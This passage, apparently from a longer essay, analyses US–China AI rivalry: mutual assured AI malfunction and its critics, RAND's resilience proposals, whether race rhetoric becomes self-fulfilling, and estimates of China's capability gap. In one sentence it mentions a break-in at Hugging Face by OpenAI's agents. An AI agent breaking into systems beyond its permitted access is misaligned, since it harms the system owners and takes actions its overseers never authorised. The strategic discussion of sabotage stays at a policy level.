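Some strategists think Washington and Beijing could deter each other from racing recklessly, even without an agreement to slow down, because each can wreck the other's AI project. Katzke and Futerman count an attack by a threatened rival among the dangers of racing, while *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), treats the threat of such an attack as the deterrent.

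### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which a country that attacks first can expect devastating retaliation.

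Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence. China is in danger if the United States loses control of the system, and also if it keeps control, because it could then dominate China. Beijing therefore has a reason to disable the project, and Washington would have the same reason if China were ahead. A government that understands this shouldn't rush to build a superintelligence, because it can expect its rival to stop it.

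Hendrycks and colleagues think governments are already in roughly this position, because today's AI projects are easy to spy on and damage. To make it safer, they propose that governments tell each other what they won't tolerate, build data centers far from cities, and respond to violations by climbing an escalation ladder, from covert interference through open cyberattacks to physical attacks and wider hostilities. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down.

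The table compares what this requires with the nuclear case.

| Requirement | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| A shared threshold | A launch is unmistakable | Progress comes in small steps, none of them obviously the one to stop |
| Visibility | Sensors pick up missiles in time to respond | Data centers are easy to see, better algorithms are not |
| A response that works | A retaliatory strike is very hard to intercept | Sabotage may only cause a delay |
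| No slide into war | Neither side has to fire for the threat to work | A state may have to carry out small attacks to show it is serious |
| Common understanding | Both sides have known the logic for decades | The idea dates from 2025 |

Wildeford and Delaney draw most of these contrasts in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that nuclear deterrence is the wrong test for MAIM. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to act before the danger arrives. So MAIM doesn't require a government to know who attacked it, they argue, because the fear of anonymous sabotage can also deter.

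That seems right, but acting beforehand makes the threshold and visibility problems worse. A government that preempts has to guess what is about to happen, rather than respond to something it knows has happened.

### Where the line is

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. They say disruption is clearly warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival country is engineering the next generation without human help.

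The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) also warns of salami slicing, in which a developer approaches the line in steps too small to justify an attack. AI companies have since taken some large steps. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but no government is known to have treated this as grounds for sabotage, and it is hard to say what larger share should count.

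Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has tested the threat by taking down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to talk and, if talks fail, to use small escalations as a warning.

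The power grid is a rather favorable example for deterrence, because someone has to order an attack on it, and a country can stay well away from the line by not attacking. But AI developers get closer to a recursion by doing their ordinary work, and a threat against ordinary work is hard to believe.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers, which rivals could monitor more easily. But deterrence would then prevent advanced AI altogether, including its benefits, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to stop only the most destabilizing projects.

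### What a rival can see

Even with an agreed threshold, each government would have to know when the other was about to cross it. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that chips, computing power and data centers are poor guides to progress because better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek built its R1 model far more cheaply than comparable American models, and senior officials from two US administrations said they were surprised when it was released in January 2025.

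A government could miss a breakthrough of this kind, or mistake a national cloud service's stockpile of chips for a dash. False alarms would be a serious problem even for good intelligence services. Suppose one large project in 20 is a real dash, and a service flags 90 percent of real dashes and 10 percent of harmless projects. Out of 200 projects, it would flag 9 real dashes and 19 harmless projects, so about two in three alarms would be false.

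Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI points out that this is circular. The threat is supposed to deter a particular kind of project, but a government can't aim it at such projects until inspections have located them. To make the threat before then, the government would have to target things unconnected with dangerous AI, which looks a lot more like blackmail than self-defense.

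### Whether sabotage would stop a project

MIRI also doubts that sabotage can do more than slow a project down. Developers can restore an earlier saved version of a model, and computing power is spread over many sites and owners. In the war games its essay describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, but both kept going at a reduced speed.

How much this matters depends on the size of the prize. If a government values winning at 100, staying out at 0 and a wrecked project at −10, a dash is worth trying unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 91 percent (100 ÷ 110). If the rival also threatens wider punishment, so that failure is worth −100, a 50 percent chance is enough to deter the dash. The less reliable the sabotage, the further the threat has to extend beyond AI, and the more dangerous it becomes. Analysts at RAND, an American research organization,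 go further and argue that giving up a project is about as bad as losing it to sabotage. If so, a government loses nothing extra by trying and failing, and any chance of success makes the dash worthwhile.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A state that insisted on racing would have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would slow its progress, and ignoring warnings would reveal its intentions. This is a more modest claim than the analogy with nuclear weapons suggests.

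In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025), Delaney estimated the probability of each step in the argument, assuming the United States leads. He gave a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that it will then resort to sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will then back down. The product is about 25 percent, which he describes as the chance that such dynamics slow AI by at least six months.

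Delaney's 25 percent figure looks too low by his own definitions. He counts the second step as true only if the attacks delay American development by six months, so the first two steps already give a 42 percent chance of that delay. The 25 percent is the chance that the delay happens and Washington also gives in. His second step also leaves out the outcome deterrence is meant to produce, in which the threat works and nobody attacks.

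### The war it should prevent

A strike on a nuclear-armed country's AI projects might start the war that MAIM is meant to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same threat to show that vague red lines can deter. If that threat has protected the American power grid, it may well protect American data centers too, in which case China's threat of sabotage isn't credible.

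Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear program. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the comparison shows little about what China and the United States would dare to do to each other.

Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race. They argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack even if no one had proposed a doctrine, and that warnings and escalation ladders make the result less chaotic. The right comparison is therefore with an unregulated race, and against that baseline a ladder that states understand is probably better than improvisation. But that doesn't mean governments should become more willing to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want norms to shift toward accepting sabotage in self-defense, which would also make it easier to launch strikes based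 on false alarms.

### The reason to act early

The country that is behind has the most to gain from a strike, as Karl Mueller of RAND explains in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). If the leader threatens to answer sabotage in kind, the laggard may gladly accept the exchange, because both would lose their AI projects and the leader's is worth more.

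Waiting can also make sabotage less likely to work. If its chance of working is 60 percent this year but 20 percent next year, once the leader has protected its data centers, a laggard that waits for better intelligence loses two thirds of its chance. The leader can work this out too, and may decide to attack the laggard's forces before they attack its data centers. Each side then has a reason to strike first only because the other side does.

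Beliefs about what AGI will deliver can strengthen or weaken deterrence. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought it gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Mueller accordingly advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI will do for it. He also thinks that leaders usually avoid large risks, and that China might prefer to let the United States develop AGI first and then copy it, in which case an attack would destroy what China hoped to copy.

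### Mazarr's alternative

Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, proposes the reverse of MAIM. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that nuclear peace lasted because neither side could gain by striking first when the other could always hit back, not because either constantly threatened to strike first. He wants AI projects, and whole societies, to be similarly hard to knock out. He calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium", which depends on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

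Under this form of restraint, the two governments would formally commit not to sabotage each other's AI progress, and would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest they mean to subjugate anyone. They wouldn't slow their own AI development, and Mazarr wants the United States to keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind.

Assurance means giving the rival grounds to believe this, for instance by being open about military doctrine and working together against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. It is meant to show the rival that it need not panic, unlike MAIM, which relies on the threat of what will happen if the rival goes too far. Mazarr concedes that promises alone won't do much when the two countries trust each other so little, so he also proposes better intelligence on the other side's progress.

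The centerpiece is resilience, which means dispersing, concealing and defending AI facilities, and keeping spares. For the rest of society, it means much stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure, and practice at running essential services when systems fail. The two proposals contradict each other on resilience because MAIM works only while projects stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore discourage protecting projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Mueller notes that a country can't maximize both its protection and the vulnerability that reassures its rivals.

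Which advice is better depends a good deal on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects a long series of steps, with uneven progress across fields and no single moment at which one country could disarm another. On that view, the main danger is a series of separate emergencies that can't be resolved by sabotaging a rival's data centers. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was one such emergency, and neither a Chinese strike nor the threat of one would have helped. If Mazarr is wrong about speed, though, his plan would help a country hide and protect a rush to superintelligence.

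Even if he is right about speed, his plan has a tension, because he wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI while concealing parts of its own. If China follows the same advice, both countries will know less. A dispersed, hidden and well-funded American program might also look to Beijing like preparation for a dash, whatever Washington had promised.

Other RAND work takes a similar approach. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or limit its pace. In July 2026, RAND published another argument that even modest advantages in resilience could let a country that loses the race to advanced AI pull ahead later. If governments believed this, a country that had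 fallen behind would have less reason to attack.

### Not yet an off-ramp

Deterrence can start without a treaty, but its defenders expect it to need something like one. MAIM doesn't provide an off-ramp, at least at first, because it requires both countries to stay exposed to sabotage for as long as it lasts. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will be temporary, holding off a dash for some years while the threat of sabotage pushes governments into inspections and then into agreements they can enforce. They write that if states are rational and take no cooperative measures, "escalation is unavoidable". Delaney likewise thinks a lasting standoff would depend on verification, since a government that can't check on its rival will be tempted to break out first.

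Mazarr's plan isn't an off-ramp either, because companies and governments would still develop AI as fast as they chose. It would make a later slowdown less frightening, since a country that can withstand an attack has less to fear from being briefly behind. It would also make a slowdown harder to verify if the data centers had been scattered and hidden by then.

Pride may be another obstacle to a deal. Wildeford and Delaney expect American politicians to call any deal made under threat of sabotage a surrender to blackmail. Delaney suggests that the US government could instead say it was holding back because of its own worries about safety. The public would find that easier to believe if the threats had stayed private and no sabotage had yet come to light.

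## The case that the race story makes itself true

People who want to win the AI race, call it off or deter the other side from finishing it mostly agree that a race is under way. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI governance, disagrees in a 2025 paper titled *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He and other critics think American leaders have misdescribed the contest with China, and that doing so could bring about the race they describe. These two claims need separate evidence, because governments might act the same way without a false story.

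### A misdescribed contest

In the race story Ó hÉigeartaigh describes, the first country to reach AGI gains a decisive and lasting advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes him on the story's assumptions, which include that AI can speed up AI research and that past a certain point the leader can keep or widen its lead indefinitely. He considers it plausible that AI will reach such a point, but he disputes that two countries are already racing for it. In The Wire China, he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue that China is mostly trying to spread AI through its economy, and that the race to AGI "is being run between U.S. companies".

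Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, argues that the AI race has no finish line. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he distinguishes four kinds of competition. In a simple race, the goal is to be first at some benchmark. An arms race depends on secrecy and on denying things to the enemy. An innovation race can have many winners. A platform race never ends, and the measure of success is how many people build on your technology. He thinks Washington is putting its money into benchmarks and denial while Chinese companies compete on adoption. Babic and Wong likewise think both countries could gain more by working together than by working alone.

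Graylin's evidence is mostly commercial. The most popular model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025, and Chinese models cost about a tenth as much as American ones that were only slightly better. This is good evidence that nobody has a lasting lead now, but weaker evidence against Aschenbrenner, who expects leads to become decisive later, once AI systems do the research.

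Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing is most concerned with how describing AI as a race affects relations between the countries. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao argues that the description leads officials to read even precautions as hostile moves. AI makes this worse because a malfunction can look like an attack and leave little time to find out which it was. Xiao proposes small remedies, such as joint exercises on system failures, agreed terminology and a way to communicate about AI incidents, and doesn't ask the two countries to stop competing. Washington and Beijing agreed to an incident channel in September 2026, so the race story has not ruled out every such step.

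### How the idea reached Washington

The fullest history is Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which traces American fears of losing the race to 2017. That year China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Also that year, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate about the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, said that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

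Researchers noticed early that talk of an AI race could help bring one about. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of talking about a race from the risks of running one. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) advised people in the field to avoid needlessly adversarial rhetoric in case it became self-fulfilling.

At that time most of the talk was about AI in general. People who worried about safety contributed a lot to the idea of a race to AGI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the idea partly to "compute governance", the proposal to control AI by controlling the chips it runs on. Its supporters at first wanted to prevent anyone from misusing AI. In 2021 and 2022 they shifted their attention to China as a state that might misuse AI or reach AGI first.

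Their ideas reached government through people who went to work there. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Eric Schmidt chaired, called for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, worked at the commission. According to Transformer, which drew on a report in WIRED, he was one of a few officials who did the key work on the chip controls of October 2022. Several of these officials had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank. ChatGPT came out a month after the controls, and the belief that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly and give its first owner lasting dominance became popular in policy circles. In January 2025 Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with President Biden's senior staff "came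 back to China".

Companies used the race story to argue against regulation. When California considered a bill in 2024 that would have required safety testing of powerful models, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and cited the need to beat China as a reason to relax copyright rules on training data, among other things. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz announcing a hearing with the words "The way to beat China in the AI race is to outrace them". The paper argues that such talk weakens regulation at home and reduces international agreements to statements of principle.

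This history shows that companies found the race story useful. It's harder to say how much it influenced officials, and the intelligence official who heard Altman's pitch wasn't persuaded. The Biden administration withheld chips from China in order to win the race, while David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, preferred to sell them to China for the same reason. So belief in a race can't by itself explain which policy a government chooses. That belief may better explain why people who wanted rules for their own sake had to argue that the rules wouldn't help China.

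Transformer's account also comes from people who have a position in the debate. It draws on a paper its author was writing with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Transformer discloses that its main funder is a foundation that also funded some of the think tanks in the story.

### How the options in between disappear

A zero-sum description leaves out any disaster both sides would share, so even a three-month joint pause or an exchange of testing methods looks like a pure loss to whoever is ahead. Xiao observes that politicians then find it hard to propose cooperation without appearing to concede an advantage.

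A zero-sum description also makes the rival's proposals look worse. People tend to think less of an offer when it comes from an opponent, which psychologists call **reactive devaluation**. In an experiment from the 1980s, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for drastic nuclear cuts by both sides. Among those told the plan came from President Reagan, 90 percent thought it was favorable to the United States or even-handed, compared with 80 percent of those told it came from unnamed policy analysts and only 44 percent of those told it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

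In *Reactive devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" peace proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues found the same tendency in a live conflict. Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when they believed Palestinians had written it. A rival's approval can also reduce support for a compromise. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponent's reaction* (2006), Israeli Jews liked a compromise better if the press report said the Palestinians had rejected it. The report affected doves, whose support a compromise needs most, but not hawks.

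It can be reasonable to discount a rival's offer. *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out that when you are unsure what a proposal is worth, it makes sense to consider who supports it. How much to discount the offer depends on how far you think your interests conflict. Suppose that of 100 possible AI deals, 50 are good for the United States and 50 are good for China, and that China proposes only deals that are good for China. If 40 deals are good for both countries, a Chinese proposal has a 40 in 50 chance of being good for the United States, so China's support for it is encouraging. If only 10 are good for both, the chance is 10 in 50, and in a strictly zero-sum contest it is zero. An official who believes the race is zero-sum therefore has reason, given that belief, to reject every Chinese offer without reading it.

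Something like this already happens in American politics. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at an event with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, Transformer reports. The head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said lawmakers calling for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

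But governments can study a text for months, while the pedestrians in the experiments heard a one-sentence summary. Reagan and Gorbachev did sign a treaty in 1987 that eliminated a whole class of missiles. The experiments suggest that a rival's offer has to be better than a friend's to be judged as favorably, but they don't show that it will fail.

Public promises to win are another obstacle, because a leader who has made one loses political support by settling. *Topology of a Gordian Knot* (Assouline and Trager, 2015) reports how a representative sample of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza judged a peace settlement with Israel. They approved of the same terms more when the researchers framed them as a negotiating defeat for Israel. An American president could likewise present an AI agreement as China backing down, but people in China would hear that message too.

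American voters may be more flexible than their leaders' language suggests. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Change Research, 2026) reports an April poll in which a majority chose stricter AI rules even if that could mean ceding the lead to China. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats thought it important for the United States to be the leader in AI. If these polls are right, Trump would risk more with his own party than with the country as a whole. But a forced choice in a poll is a poor guide to how people would react if China actually took the lead.

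Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argues that American companies aim their warnings about the AI race at Washington, but Beijing hears them too. If Chinese leaders believed the warnings, they would have reason to catch up by any means or to stop the United States, perhaps by disrupting the supply of advanced chips from Taiwan. Americans would then see their response as proof that the warnings were right. Werner accepts that AI is too powerful to let a rival have the advantage, so one can worry about this feedback loop and still believe the stakes are real.

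There is a little direct testimony that American talk of a race is heard in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the Washington think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it describes a specific way American language could weaken restraint in Beijing.

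### The perceptual dilemma

The psychologist Scott Plous studied whether mistaken beliefs could sustain an arms race by themselves. Scholars usually modeled the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each superpower does better by arming whatever the other does. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), Plous proposed a **perceptual dilemma** instead. Each side most wants both to cut arms and most fears disarming while the other arms, but each believes the other would most like to be the only one armed.

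Suppose, with invented numbers, that each government values both holding back at 3, racing alone at 2, both racing at 1 and holding back alone at 0. If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. It should hold back if *p* is above one half. Two governments with these preferences will both race if each puts the other's chance of holding back at 40 percent, and each will then see the other's racing as confirmation of its doubts.

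In this example, speeches that lower *p* from 60 to 40 percent would start a race, but lowering it from 30 to 10 percent would change nothing, because the government was going to race anyway. The race story is therefore most dangerous between rivals who are close to trusting each other, and Washington and Beijing don't seem to be.

Plous's evidence came from a survey of the US Senate, answers from people standing in for the Soviet elite, and a review of both sides' public declarations. He concluded that the perceptual dilemma might fit the superpowers better than the prisoner's dilemma did. His later paper *The Nuclear Arms Race* (1993) added surveys in which members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset estimated what American and Soviet leaders wanted. These are indirect ways to learn what Soviet leaders preferred, and a senator risks nothing by telling a researcher that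 he would like both sides to disarm.

Plous (1987) also tested ways to end the competition. Some players faced an opponent who copied their moves, and others faced one who cooperated unconditionally at first and only then began copying. Plain copying kept the competition going. Graylin advises the two countries to play tit-for-tat, starting with cooperation. Plous's result suggests that the cooperative start is very important, because rivals who are already competing will keep competing if they simply match each other. In 1993, Plous recommended a clear series of disarmament steps with a time limit.

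### Experiments on race messages

The best-known experiment on AI race messages dates from 2019. In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe randomly assigned Americans to read one of three short news articles, or none. One article quoted a national security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third carried the same warning and quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Participants then said how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even at the risk of a worse arms race, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

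Most of the messages had little effect. The exception was the article with the Musk quotation, which reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The call to stay ahead of China had no clear effect on either answer. Support for military AI was also almost unrelated to support for cooperation, with a correlation of −0.05. If the public had absorbed a zero-sum picture, the correlation should have been strongly negative.

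The exception may be a fluke. Three articles and two questions give six possible effects. Even if no article had any real effect, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5 percent threshold would be about one in four (1 − 0.95⁶, treating the tests as independent). The Hawking article gave the same warning about war but didn't have the same effect, which adds to the doubt.

A bigger problem for this question is that Zhang and Dafoe told everyone at the start, including the people who read no article, that "Leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning". The experiment therefore compared arguments about what to do in an arms race and couldn't measure the effect of describing one.

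A newer and much smaller experiment suggests that the race story may not make itself true. The post *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a test on 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a common topic. About half of them first imagined being an American president who learns of a Chinese AI breakthrough. All of them then estimated the chances of four cooperative actions between the countries, and imagining the crisis seems to have raised the estimates. Groups of about 21 can reveal only a large effect, and these participants were already thinking about the danger of AI. Still, a frightening story could make people look for ways to end the race as well as ways to win it.

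### The reply that rivalry came first

Defenders of the race description can answer that it is mostly accurate and that the rivalry would exist whatever anyone called it. *The Great AI Game*, from oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, though not for other countries. The order of events also gives this view some support. China announced its goal of AI leadership before American companies began citing that goal. Werner describes China's $47.5 billion chip fund as part of its response to American controls, but the fund was the third round of such state investment in a decade, so the policy was older than the controls.

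Opinion research suggests the same order. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 38 percent of 2,000 respondents rated their concern about China leading the world in AI at 10 out of 10. People who knew AI products better cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that the worry comes from wider feelings about China. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since people who have never used a chatbot may have picked up the worry from speeches about the race.

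Samm Sacks told Transformer that in Washington you can attach the word "China" to anything and "get it done". She meant this as criticism, but it helps the defenders. If the word works for any policy, the hostility must have existed before AI companies used it.

The National Institute for Public Policy's *The “Action Reaction” Arms Race Narrative* (2021) attacks a similar theory about nuclear weapons. For sixty years, critics of American weapons programs have argued that each program provokes a response and that restraint would end the race. The institute thinks commentators repeat this without carefully examining what the Soviet Union did. If a rival builds for its own reasons, softer American language won't slow it down.

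The critics also disagree on whether the prophecy has come true. According to the Cairo Review essay, the arms race to AGI "now appears to be a self-fulfilling prophecy". Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that China isn't racing to AGI. If they are right, eight years of American race talk had failed to start a Chinese race by 2025. If the real race is between American companies competing for investors and customers, the story about China can't have created it, although it may have helped the companies avoid rules that would have slowed them.

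I think there is fairly good evidence for the more modest claim that the rivalry is real and that describing it as zero-sum makes it harder to manage.

A false belief can add to a real rivalry, as the imagined "missile gap" of the late 1950s did. Calling AI development a race may also add to the rivalry more through the policies it encourages than through the rhetoric itself. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American technology controls lead China to seek its own leverage and each side's measures grow more aggressive. If belief in a race produced the controls, it contributed to the Chinese response even if nobody in Beijing paid attention to American speeches about a race.

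### Evidence that would separate the two

One way to test whether hostile language matters is to look at a case where it wasn't matched by policy. Trump kept the language of dominance but allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China. If Beijing reacted mainly to restrictions, it should have welcomed the chips. Instead it made Chinese companies get approval to buy them, and Graylin cites remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggesting that Nvidia had sold none by the time Graylin wrote. Hostile language could explain this response, but China may also have wanted its own chip industry all along, or learned from the 2022 controls not to depend on American suppliers. It would be more informative to see how China responded if American leaders softened their language and left the chip rules alone.

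Dated records of Chinese decisions would help too. If officials raised AGI budgets soon after an American speech and cited it in their discussions, the critics would have a strong case. If they cited chip controls, the cause would be American policy rather than the speech. If they had settled the budgets before the speech, the rivalry would have predated it.

An experiment could test whether calling the situation a race has an effect of its own. Researchers would give American and Chinese officials the same facts about both countries' AI, but call the situation a race for only half of them. They would then ask each official whether he wanted mutual restraint and whether he thought the other government did. Plous's theory predicts that the word "race" would mostly change the second answer. If the word changed neither answer, the critics would have to look for the harm in chip controls and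 lobbying rather than in the wording.

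## How much does being first decide?

Arguments for racing to AGI usually treat three claims as one: that the first country to build it would gain an advantage, that the advantage would last, and that it would be decisive even against a country with nuclear weapons. Someone can accept one and doubt the next. The United States gained an advantage by building the atomic bomb first, but its monopoly lasted four years and never let it dictate to the Soviet Union.

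### What a first mover gains

Some of the best evidence that being first is worth something comes from a joint statement of 5 December 2026. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always been there for anyone able to find them. The companies told the US government and are withholding their methods. They don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and the newer "post-quantum" encryption standards don't share them. They plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

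It isn't clear how serious the flaws are. On 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but the same day it and two other agencies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Progress has been fast in any case. As recently as July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which affected any system in use.

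A government that learns of such a flaw before its rivals do can repair its own systems first. Depending on the flaw, it might also be able to read or forge other people's messages in the meantime. That would be a first-mover advantage that required no new factories or weapons.

Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports both sides of the argument. Neither relied on a unique insight, so a Chinese laboratory with a similar model could presumably find them too, and the joint statement warns that "American labs are not the only research labs". But both companies are American, and nobody in China could buy or copy from the models they used.

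The companies are keeping private how far apart the two discoveries were. If the gap was a few weeks, models probably gain the ability to find these flaws once they reach a certain level, and a laboratory eight months behind would get there about eight months later. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the Americans found the flaws in September 2026. The Chinese laboratory would then find them in May 2027, around the time Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish their defenses. That lead would be long enough for two well-prepared companies to protect themselves, but too short for most other organizations.

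If China found the same flaws, the date would therefore be strong evidence of how long this kind of advantage lasts. Settling whether it is an advantage at all would require evidence that a government had used a capability its rival lacked to get something it couldn't otherwise have had, such as the rival's military communications. Governments tend to keep such evidence secret for decades.

### How far behind China is

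Most measurements from 2026 put the best released Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. In April, CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Digital Today reported that the model scored about as well on CAISI's nine benchmark tests as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was released the previous August. The research group Epoch AI uses a single index of general capability, while Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has concentrated on hacking skills, in results that Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 465*. Graylin, who gives the lowest estimate, thinks the gap has narrowed from more than a year to two or three months.

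| Estimate | Gap | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, spring 2026 | About 8 months | Match a Chinese model to an older American one with similar scores | Covers one Chinese model |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Compare the best models of each country on one index | An average over years can hide recent change |
| Epoch AI, first months of 2026 | 4 months | Compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones on the same index | Open against closed isn't quite China against America |
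| AISI, quoted by Clark | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 | 70 tests of narrow hacking skills | Covers only hacking and only open-weight models |
| Graylin, spring 2026 | 2 to 3 months | None given | Hard to check |

In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in tests of web-page coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the release had reset the race overnight. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Kimi K3 outscored OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12.

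A week later the two governments' testers found a much larger gap in hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the best American models took full control of the target software in 20 of 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the American models reached step 28.5. The comparison is imperfect because the testers limited how much text each model could process and switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary users can't do. Still, Kimi K3 was close to the frontier in one skill and well behind in another that matters more to a military, so a single number of months can't describe how far behind it was.

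Newer figures are harder to use. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent in October, but converting a percentage of a test score into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be as long as nine months, but that figure is not a measurement.

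Even a good estimate of the gap in months can mislead, because it depends on how fast the leader is moving. Epoch AI's four-month gap between open and closed models corresponds to 8 points on its index. Epoch calculates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months. So the leaders had probably been moving faster than the trend. When leaders speed up, the same gap in ability equals fewer months, even though the follower hasn't caught up at all.

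All these estimates also leave out unreleased models, such as those behind the December discoveries. If American companies hold back a finished model for four months and Chinese companies for one, a measured gap of seven months is really ten (7 + 4 − 1).

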